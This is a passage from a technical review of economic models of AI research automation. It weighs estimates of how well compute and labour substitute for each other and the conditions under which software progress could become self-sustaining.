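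The model also treats better work on a task as if it were more work. An AI system with much better research taste than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on the tasks that need taste. Within each task, the model therefore still implies that enough first-year students would equal Alec Radford, although Tadepalli considers this problem less serious there. For the same reason, the model can't represent the superhuman taste that drives the AI Futures Project's fastest scenarios.

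### Partial automation without a ceiling

Parker Whitfill, in an online discussion of the work with Wu, considered what happens if human and AI labour combine in a Cobb-Douglas function before either meets experiment compute:

effective labour = L^(1 − f) · N^f

In a Cobb-Douglas model, a fixed number of people with enough AI workers can supply any amount of research labour. When AI can do half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises effective labour tenfold. Partial automation can also sustain an acceleration, but if AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the feedback is only f times as strong as with full automation. If full automation gave returns of 1.07, AI would have to do more than 93% of the tasks for the acceleration to last.

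Whitfill also said that if AI research includes tasks that only people can do, those tasks will always be a bottleneck. The Cobb-Douglas example, in which σ is 1, seems to contradict this. Although it produces nothing without people, unlimited AI work on the other tasks can make up for a shortage of people, which is not possible when σ is below 1. Whitfill offered the function only as an example and had no firm view about which function is right.

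This is Lifland's objection applied to tasks instead of to labour and compute. Someone who doubts that endless experiments can replace researchers has reason to doubt that endless coding can replace deciding what to code. Kwa treats the two cases differently, using σ = 1 between labour and compute but σ = 0 between tasks. The forecast therefore allows unlimited speed from more experiment compute but not from more AI workers with the same skills.

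### Weak links

Many economists think tasks in research, and in the economy generally, are strong complements. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", because improving the other links does not make a chain stronger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), disagreement about weak links explains most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and those of AI researchers.

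The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculated how far weak links would limit research if AI were infinitely productive. With σ = 0.5 and a third of the research budget initially spent on machines, research progresses at most 4 times as fast if AI automates 25% of human tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it automates 90%. The second figure exceeds the 100 in the earlier table because the machines that researchers already use also become infinitely productive. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks.

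The value σ = 0.5 comes from a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of fields of science and invention. They found that the contributions were complements in every field. This evidence concerns people working with people, and it may not carry over to people working with AI. Benjamin Jones adds a more intuitive argument. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take a lifetime and a computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced nearly as dramatically.

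AI research may be less constrained than most fields. Benjamin Jones argues that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in areas such as software design and pure mathematics, where thinking is nearly all of the work. Jones expects much smaller gains in fields that depend on experiments. AI research has features of both kinds of field. Much of the work is writing software, but researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works.

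In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the weak-links argument to the whole American economy, with σ = 0.3. By their calculation, infinitely productive AI on tasks that make up a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Infinite productivity on 95% of tasks would raise it only 3.6-fold. These figures assume that the people who did the automated work do not move to other tasks. If people had done all the work and then all moved to the remaining 5%, output would rise 72-fold, the same figure that the formula for Tadepalli's ceiling gives.

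Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve.

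In the computer-industry version, the explosion also happens if the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Tadepalli's model allows acceleration for the same reason. In both models, a fixed share of human work eventually stops the acceleration, unlike a share that keeps shrinking fast enough.

Replying to the commenter basil.halperin, who had cited both papers, Kwa suggested that the main disagreement is whether AI research is much easier to automate than work in the wider economy. Kwa noted that Jones and Tonetti let AI increase the production of ideas but do not model work at AI companies. Their model supports this reading, because it assumes that a single process automates research and all other production at the same pace. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring a building and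 running a kindergarten class, none of which AI companies need to improve their software.

Kwa's reply is a good reason to expect automation to rise faster at AI companies than in the economy as a whole. But AI research could still have weak links of its own, and Benjamin Jones's argument is specifically about research.

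## How well compute and labour replace each other: arguments and estimates

Economists have often measured how well workers and machines replace each other, but almost never in AI research. Forecasters debating AI research mostly discuss the reverse of Lifland's case, in which AI systems supply a growing amount of labour while the stock of chips stays the same. A CES function uses the same ρ in both cases, so forecasters use evidence about one to predict the other.

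### The case for strong complementarity

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI research needs both thinking and experimental data, and that plenty of one probably cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Epoch AI found no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it looked at other industries. In 2014 the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing was 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity this strong would end a self-sustaining acceleration before software became ten times as efficient.

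An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights on compute and labour, unlimited labour could make research at most five or six times as fast.

Epoch AI did not publish the calculation behind its tenfold limit, but a simple one gives a similar answer. It assumes that AI systems do all the research labour and that their number rises in proportion to software efficiency. Progress then accelerates only while the elasticity of research output with respect to labour is above the difficulty exponent, β. With equal weights on compute and labour, that elasticity starts at 0.5 and falls as labour becomes abundant. The acceleration ends after a sevenfold improvement in software if β is 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range, and never starts if β is 0.65.

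Epoch AI also notes that, among the kinds of software it studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but doesn't show how well labour could replace them. Epoch AI adds that programming tools have automated much of researchers' work without greatly speeding up science. This suggests that research tasks are complements, but is only indirect evidence about how well labour can replace experiments. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is poor and that σ could be 1 or more in AI research.

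### Davidson's counterarguments

Tom Davidson wrote *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* partly as a reply to Epoch AI. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and argued that ρ is probably higher for AI research than most of these estimates. Some of the reasons are general doubts about the estimates, which are hard to make and come from much smaller changes in the ratio of labour to capital.

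Most estimates also measure what happens soon after the inputs change. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well until it reorganises. Over longer periods, inputs seem to replace each other more easily, and Cobb-Douglas describes long-run economic growth fairly well. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms invent production methods that suit whatever they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so research might behave almost as if ρ were zero.

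Studies of factories measure labour by counting workers, but AI systems may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that research would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Better researchers might not soon run short of compute, even if more researchers of the same quality would.

Research also depends on the number of experiments a company can run, which can grow without new chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful, and that these need to get larger as models do. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from relatively smaller experiments. Also, over the past decade the largest training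 runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world's chips could support fewer experiments close to that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is weaker evidence about individual companies, which may have kept up the number of such experiments by spending more.

Davidson's most direct argument is that a low ρ implies an implausibly low ceiling on the speed of progress. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times the current speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. These judgements rule out most of the economists' estimates. Davidson gives compute a weight of 0.5, so a ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2. With a weight of 0.7, which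 is closer to Kwa's figures, ρ would be about −0.1.

There may also be several ways to improve AI, and a shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks all of them. Developers might find one that works without large experiments, such as designing better experiments, building better software around existing models or using AI systems to generate training data.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. On this view, a shortage of compute would slow the early stages of an acceleration only a little but could slow the later stages a great deal. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

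### The man with the abacus

A commenter in the online discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* raised an objection closer to Lifland's case. The commenter imagined a world with today's AI researchers, where the only compute is a man with an abacus. Forecasters there could assume a ρ of about −0.4 and calculate that modern chips would make AI research only about four times as fast, which would be an underestimate by many orders of magnitude.

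Davidson replied that nobody in that world could reasonably make this calculation, because it assumes that labour and compute are both useful at the start. Without computers to test ideas on, another researcher would be worth almost nothing. The weight on compute in the CES function would therefore be close to 1, and the ceiling on what more compute could do would be enormous even at ρ = −0.4. So the example mainly shows that forecasters need the right weight to estimate the ceiling correctly.

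The commenter's historical version of the argument is harder to answer. Experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current era of AI. The number of people working on frontier AI has grown by three or four orders of magnitude, or perhaps two after adjusting for their quality and the difficulty of dividing research among many people. If ρ were −0.4, either compute or labour should have been nearly useless for much of that period.

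Suppose compute has grown 100-million-fold and labour about 3,000-fold. If the two have equal weight today, a ρ of −0.4 implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have made research only 1% faster. If they had equal weight in 2012, the same ρ implies that companies should now spend less than 2% of their research budgets on compute. In 2024, however, OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries.

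The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 fits this history much better. With equal weights today, it implies that 1% more labour in 2012 would have produced 0.17% more research, which is low but not absurd.

Davidson found the argument against the simple function compelling and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. But the argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has probably not grown. Davidson guesses that effective labour has grown about tenfold relative to these experiments. Even at ρ = −0.4, that would lower the elasticity of research output with respect to labour only from 0.5 to 0.28.

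The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but whose researchers think ten times as slowly, and whose best researchers only match OpenAI's median employee. If near-frontier experiments and labour were strong complements, this company would have more chips than it could use, and adding more would barely help. Davidson doubts this, because the company could still use the extra chips for automated searches, much as evolution produced intelligence by trial and error.

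### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and research compute for the research it wanted to do. In a CES function, this choice follows the equation

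ln(C / L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope of the line relating the two ratios is therefore σ. When σ is above 1, compute per employee rises proportionally more than the relative wage.

Compute became far cheaper relative to labour during these years, and the companies increased compute per employee by more than the price change would imply if σ were 1. The estimated σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

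But the companies may have bought so much compute because experiments had to get bigger. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by training compute. (A constant factor allows for what researchers can learn from smaller runs.) Larger models raised the price of each experiment faster than wages rose. The companies did not respond by using more people and fewer experiments, and the estimate of σ was −0.10.

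The table shows how the two estimates change with the data and method. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which indicate the likely size of the error in each estimate. Here they also include Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about their data.

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
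| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute price adjusted for software progress | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

If the standard errors reflected only differences between the companies, those in the top row would be 0.34 and 0.18. With either set of standard errors, both main estimates are more than two standard errors from 1. Each version on its own therefore rejects Cobb-Douglas, one with an estimate above 1 and the other with an estimate below 1.

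A negative σ is impossible in this model. It would mean that companies shifted towards an input because it had become relatively more expensive, which raises costs for no benefit. Zero is well within the margin of error of the −0.10 estimate, so the true value could be zero, meaning that compute and labour cannot replace each other at all. The negative estimate could also mean that the method's assumptions are wrong. For example, fast-growing companies may push up wages while they hire more people. When Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this with data on local wages, they got 0.13, with a standard error of 0.38.

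Whitfill and Wu's measure of research compute is a more serious problem. They had no direct data on it, so they applied OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024, one third of training compute, to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the second estimate can reflect only changes in headcount. They warn that the assumption could make this estimate badly wrong. A σ of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about 1% more staff when wages were 10% higher relative to the price of compute. This is very indirect evidence about whether researchers could replace experiments.

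The headcounts also include employees who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. A reader calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million in 2024, compared with the reported $1 billion. Whitfill replied that the error would not bias σ as long as it was unrelated to prices, but agreed that it should make people less confident in the results.

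It is not clear which version is right. If the first were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. Whitfill and Wu wrote in an online version that they would choose the second for this reason if they had to, but that both could be wrong. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports some support for the second. In his team's research, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also took the most compute to find and test.

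### The correction for software progress

Another reader objected that the first version ignored better algorithms. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run the same experiment with half the compute, so experiments became cheaper faster than chips did. Whitfill and Wu agreed. They assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months, adjusted the price of compute and got a σ of 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the original, although σ is now below 1.

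The new figure is very close to the AI Futures Model's median of 0.87, but the correction appears to contain a mistake. If research depends on effective compute, S · C, then software efficiency belongs on both sides of the equation:

ln(S · C / L) = σ · ln(wage · S / price of compute) + constant

The equation that Whitfill and Wu posted mistakenly has S only on the right-hand side. The error is easiest to see at σ = 1, where the function is Cobb-Douglas. Better software then multiplies research output by the same factor whatever the mix of inputs, so it should not affect how a company divides its budget. In the posted equation, however, better software makes the company buy more compute per researcher.

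If S is on both sides, and prices, compute and efficiency all follow steady trends, the adjustment brings σ closer to 1 but cannot take it below. The published figures then imply a σ of roughly 1.5, so labour and compute would still be substitutes. The adjustment does not affect the second version, because better software makes research and training compute more effective by the same factor.

### Do companies buy the right mix?

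Both versions assume that companies buy labour and compute in the cheapest proportions. One commenter doubted this, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, but doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. If so, the elasticity of output is about 2.5 times as high for labour as for compute, and the cheapest mix would have Anthropic spending about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter thought the actual ratio was 0.28, about a ninth of that.

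Whitfill pointed to figures reported for OpenAI, where salaries were 0.7 times spending on research compute. This would reduce the mismatch to about 3.5-fold. A mismatch that stayed the same every year would not affect σ, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. But the mismatch may well have changed. Whitfill accepted that very fast hiring could have added costs in recent years, and that large buyers of chips may get discounts.

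The commenter's figures are guesses, and they conflict with Kwa's forecast, in which compute has a much larger exponent than labour. Companies' budgets support Kwa only if they spend their money well.

### An older estimate from computer vision

In 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated σ from published research instead of company budgets. They used 136 results on two standard computer-vision tasks, image classification and object detection. They compared each result's improvement over earlier models with the compute it used and its authors' skill. They measured skill with a neural network trained to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal.

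Across both tasks, 1% more compute was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human skill with 0.28% to 0.30%. Estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly higher for the tasks with the most data. These estimates are the most direct support for a Cobb-Douglas model of AI research.

The study has limits as evidence about today's companies. Its data end in 2021, and its measure of compute covers the training of the published model, not all the experiments that led to it. A larger training run can also improve a model without any new idea, so some of the apparent effect of compute on research may come from scale alone. The method for estimating σ is an approximation that works best when the true value is near 1.

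### What experiments could measure

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive in September 2026 and noted that it is still unclear whether larger training runs require more experiment compute. The best evidence would come from companies that gave their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

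The managers' answers would show whether the inputs are complements. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the speed-up from doubling both inputs equals the product of the speed-ups from doubling each one separately. If the inputs are complements, the speed-up from doubling both is larger than this product. But the difference is tiny, as the following table shows. The table gives the speed of research after an increase in compute, with labour held constant and equal weights on the two inputs.

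| Increase in compute | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

No manager could tell a 41% speed-up from a 38% one. The survey could still help to set the share weight by estimating how much each input matters now. To measure ρ, a company would have to vary a team's compute at least tenfold, and preferably a hundredfold. That may be practical for a small team, but the results might not apply to a whole company.

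### When compute grows far faster than labour

None of these estimates comes from a company that kept the same staff while its compute grew enormously. The closest case is the history since AlexNet, in which compute per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold and companies still wanted more of it. This is good evidence against a ρ as low as −0.4 in the simple function, but it is consistent with both −0.15 and zero. The difference matters at large ratios of compute to labour, because the ceiling is 100 if ρ is −0.15 and infinite if ρ is zero.

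Davidson's arguments concern abundant labour, so they apply only partly to abundant compute. Fast AI systems might reorganise their research in days, but people could not reorganise theirs around abundant compute that quickly. More efficient algorithms would also increase the number of possible experiments, making it even harder for a fixed staff to keep up. And a ceiling on progress that seems too low for unlimited superintelligent researchers might be reasonable for unlimited chips and the present staff.

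If research depends on frontier experiments, more compute may not speed it up at all. Suppose a company gets a thousand times as much compute and splits it between research and training in the same proportions as before. Each frontier experiment now takes a thousand times as much compute, so the company can run only as many as it could before. With the same staff, its research output stays the same for any value of σ, including the Cobb-Douglas case. Its models would become much more capable, but its research would speed up only if it stopped making them larger or learned to rely on experiments that are smaller relative to its models.

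## What turns a speed-up into sustained acceleration

A large purchase of compute speeds up research, but under Cobb-Douglas the growth of software efficiency then slows again. Without new staff or chips, progress can keep accelerating only if better software speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvement.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares two effects of a gain in AI capability: it raises later research productivity, and it makes further progress harder. The model divides the first effect by the second. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If it is below 1, successive improvements get smaller. In the simplest version of the model, more compute speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining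 acceleration, and acceleration that has just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress for some time.

### Why a production function cannot settle the question

A production function describes a single moment, so it doesn't show how this year's research changes next year's inputs. That change occurs through accumulated software efficiency, S, and depends on how better software affects research.

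Two companies with the same Cobb-Douglas function could see their software grow very differently, depending on whether people or AI systems do the research. If people do all of it, software growth slows whenever the company's staff and compute stop growing. If AI systems do it, every improvement adds to the company's research labour, and growth may speed up.

Whether research output has a ceiling does not determine whether progress accelerates. Kwa's forecast has no ceiling, but its feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration at any values in its ranges. A CES function with a ceiling can allow acceleration for a while, because extra labour still adds a lot of research when output is far below the ceiling.

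### The three-term condition

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the feedback as a product of three elasticities. Suppose labour and compute stay constant and software efficiency rises by 1%. AI capability then rises by k%. If each 1% of capability raises research output by m%, research output rises by about m · k%. Meanwhile, the greater difficulty of further improvement lowers the growth rate of software by β%. Growth speeds up if m · k is larger than β, or

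(1/β) · m · k > 1

- The return to research, 1/β, is how much software efficiency eventually rises when research output rises by 1%.
- The response of research to capability, m, depends on how much of the work AI can do and how well it does it.
- The response of capability to software, k, shows how much more capable AI becomes when better algorithms make the same training compute go further.

Past growth rates give an estimate of the return to research, 1/β. When software efficiency grows steadily, S^β grows at the same rate as research output, so 1/β is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research output. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research output have both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure research output by its inputs, weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending.

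Cunningham and colleagues base their measure of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on a single scale using many benchmarks. Each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points to the index. They define capability as e raised to the power of the index, which makes k about 6.5.

The response of research to capability is the least certain of the three, and it may change quickly. It could fall if research runs short of experiment compute, and estimates of how well labour can replace compute are too uncertain to predict when. (Tadepalli's two conditions divide the same feedback differently, into the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of work each chip can do.)

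### Does AI research meet the condition?

With a return of 1 and a k of 6.5, acceleration sustains itself if m is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. Since 16 points correspond to a 12-fold increase in effective compute, research would have had to become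 12 times as productive to reach the threshold.

By these figures, the strength of the feedback is 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. If the strength stayed constant and research inputs kept growing, software efficiency would still eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would with the same input growth and no feedback.

The estimate could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think engineers probably overstated the fourfold gain, and it applies to the engineers' own work, not to research as a whole. If labour has an elasticity of one third in a Cobb-Douglas function, four times as much labour makes research only 1.6 times as fast. The gain is then about 3% per point.

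But the condition could also be closer to being met than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. Later points probably added more than earlier ones, because AI had become good enough to do more of the work. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the figure for those points would exceed the 15% threshold. The threshold is also lower if software has improved faster. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and research inputs still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

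In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Their note gives a reason to doubt that acceleration was already self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it is much less informative about 2027.

The value of k is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on the effects of increasing training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect, but they cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help more at large scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop adding capability until the company had more training compute. This pattern may partly reflect what researchers chose to look for, since companies whose compute grew every year had little reason to develop algorithms for small training runs. They might find more of these algorithms if their compute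 stopped growing.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow, because the feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve AI software, such as optimising code against a clear test. AI could improve rapidly at these and at mathematics, but more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

### When AI pays for its own compute

So far compute has been constant or has grown at a rate set in advance. In reality, more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their condition, so that three kinds of feedback count together:

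- Better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up research on software.
- More capable AI earns money for training compute and data, which make AI more capable directly.
- More capable AI earns money for experiment and inference compute, which speeds up research.

Acceleration sustains itself if the combined strength of the three kinds of feedback is above 1. Software feedback that is too weak to sustain acceleration alone can therefore still do so with help from the other two. The second kind could even be enough without any improvement in algorithms.

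If feedback through software has a strength of 0.56, the other two feedback channels have to supply 0.44. Feedback through training compute would supply all of that if each extra point of capability raised the company's budget by about 7%. This calculation uses the same k of 6.5 and assumes, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that a 1% larger budget adds 1% more new compute each year.

Nobody has a good estimate of the real percentage. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors pay for much of their spending. Their budgets therefore depend on what those investors expect AI to earn. A single company can also buy more chips without raising chip prices much, but the whole industry can't.

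AI's effect on the economy has been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which progress in one field of research makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. Weak links do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

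This is a striking result for such limited automation outside software, but it depends on tasks becoming automated quickly, an assumption that Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario does not include. The simulation shows how strongly the different kinds of feedback can reinforce one another, but it can't show how quickly companies could build the factories, power stations and data centres that such growth requires.

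Growing compute eases some of the bottlenecks in earlier models. A company that can run more experiments as its AI labour grows stays further from the ceiling that a CES function sets for fixed compute. Growing compute also changes the question behind Lifland's objection, because compute is now partly a result of AI progress rather than an input the forecaster specifies.

Turning money into compute takes time, though. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that growth in compute, investment and energy could continue until 2030, but listed investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or power among the most likely causes of a slowdown. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

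### Forethought's forecast after full automation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Its successor, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates how fast progress would then be. Forethought assumes that a company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, so labour rises 900-fold. It also assumes that compute stays constant and that the company never pauses for people to catch up.

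Forethought estimated the initial speed-up in software progress in several ways:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' estimates of the overall effect | 10 |
| The same researchers' estimates for each source of speed-up, combined | 28 |
| Researchers' estimates of how much less compute would slow them down | 21 |
| Cobb-Douglas function | 15 |

The Cobb-Douglas calculation uses an exponent of 0.5 for labour, so thinking 30 times as fast makes research 30^0.5, or about 5.5, times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers helps less, because Forethought allows for duplicated work by raising the number of workers to a power of 0.6 before applying the exponent. Research then becomes 30^0.3, or about 2.8, times as fast. Together, the two effects make research about 15 times as fast.

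Forethought chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements. Complementarity would be another reason for caution. With the same labour and equal weights, a CES function gives a speed-up of 8.7 at the AI Futures Model's median of ρ = −0.155, and 4.3 at ρ = −0.4.

Progress then accelerates if software doubles more than once each time total research labour doubles. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate started at 1.4, based on computer vision data. Forethought raised it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because companies keep improving models after their main training run. It then lowered the figure to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger hardware to develop new algorithms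 for, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030.

Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the evidence for acceleration is weak. Forethought's figure is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 because it describes AI that has replaced human researchers, while theirs describes AI that helps them.

At the median values, the acceleration would also be mild. Software would have to double about 20 times for the pace of progress to double once. Progress would start slowing long before that, as software neared its limits, so most of the gain would come from the initial speed-up.

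The table gives Forethought's probabilities that a given amount of AI progress, measured in years at the recent pace, happens within a short period. For comparison, the last column gives the probabilities if software progress stayed at its initial speed-up, which is drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

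| Amount of progress and period | Forethought's model | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the model's probabilities are almost the same as they would be at a constant pace, because runs that accelerate roughly balance runs that slow down. Acceleration makes a large difference only to the chance of a short burst of extremely fast progress. A sceptic of the one-year figures would therefore do better to question the initial speed-up first, which rests on a few surveys and simple calculations.

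Three years of progress at the recent pace is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Forethought expects this to take AI from the level of top human researchers to well above human level in many fields. A large one-off speed-up could therefore move AI rapidly towards superintelligence, provided that progress did not slow too quickly afterwards.

### Work that AI systems cannot do in parallel

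Forethought's calculation assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up research by the same percentage. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible for very large numbers of researchers. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to make improvements, test them and build on the results.

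Trammell proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the labour and other inputs available or the company's ability to use them at the same time. Software that coordinates many AI agents, for example, raises that ability. If P is the most research a company can usefully do at once, the earlier law of motion becomes

dS/dt = min(R, P) · S^(1 − β)

Suppose P rises in proportion to S^φ. Once P limits progress, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(φ − β). Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as R, the limit has no effect. If P grows more slowly than R but φ exceeds β, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If φ equals β, progress is only exponential, however many AI researchers the company has.

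One cause is the time each experiment takes, which more chips can shorten only so far. Another is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results. Automated researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which may greatly raise P when they first replace people. But Trammell argues that this would be a one-time gain.

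Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Developers might solve this by making AI systems more varied. They might also rely on more intelligent systems rather than a larger number of them, and Trammell's limit on numbers would then matter less.

There is little evidence on how fast P could grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly, and each 1% gain cost an estimated $2,500 or so.

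The result suggests that more inference compute can quickly stop helping. But the agents' curve comes from a single run, and better agents might get further. The experiment also doesn't distinguish the limits of working in parallel from the difficulty of finding more improvements. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, which would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

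### The length of a development cycle

A better algorithm often speeds up research only after the company has trained, tested and deployed a new AI model. In Burtsev's model, each development cycle can multiply the effect of a small improvement by at most the feedback ratio. If the ratio is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can double at most every six months, even with unlimited research output. More compute removes this limit only if it also shortens the cycle.

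Forethought tested how much the time needed for training runs would change its forecast. A company can use some of its software improvements to shorten training runs instead of making models more capable. In one version of the model, the length of a training run has to halve each time the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. If software efficiency would otherwise have to double five times for the pace to double, it has to double six times under this requirement.

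Accounting for training time hardly changes the probability of three years of progress within one year, because acceleration contributes so little to that probability. Training time would matter much more if AI improved greatly within days or weeks.

A shortage of data could also slow progress, though money can relieve it more easily than it can shorten a sequence of steps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies can pay for new data for the later stages of training, and AI systems may help to produce it. If AI systems can't produce data that teaches new skills, better software will improve capability less, and the feedback will weaken.

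### How much better software can get

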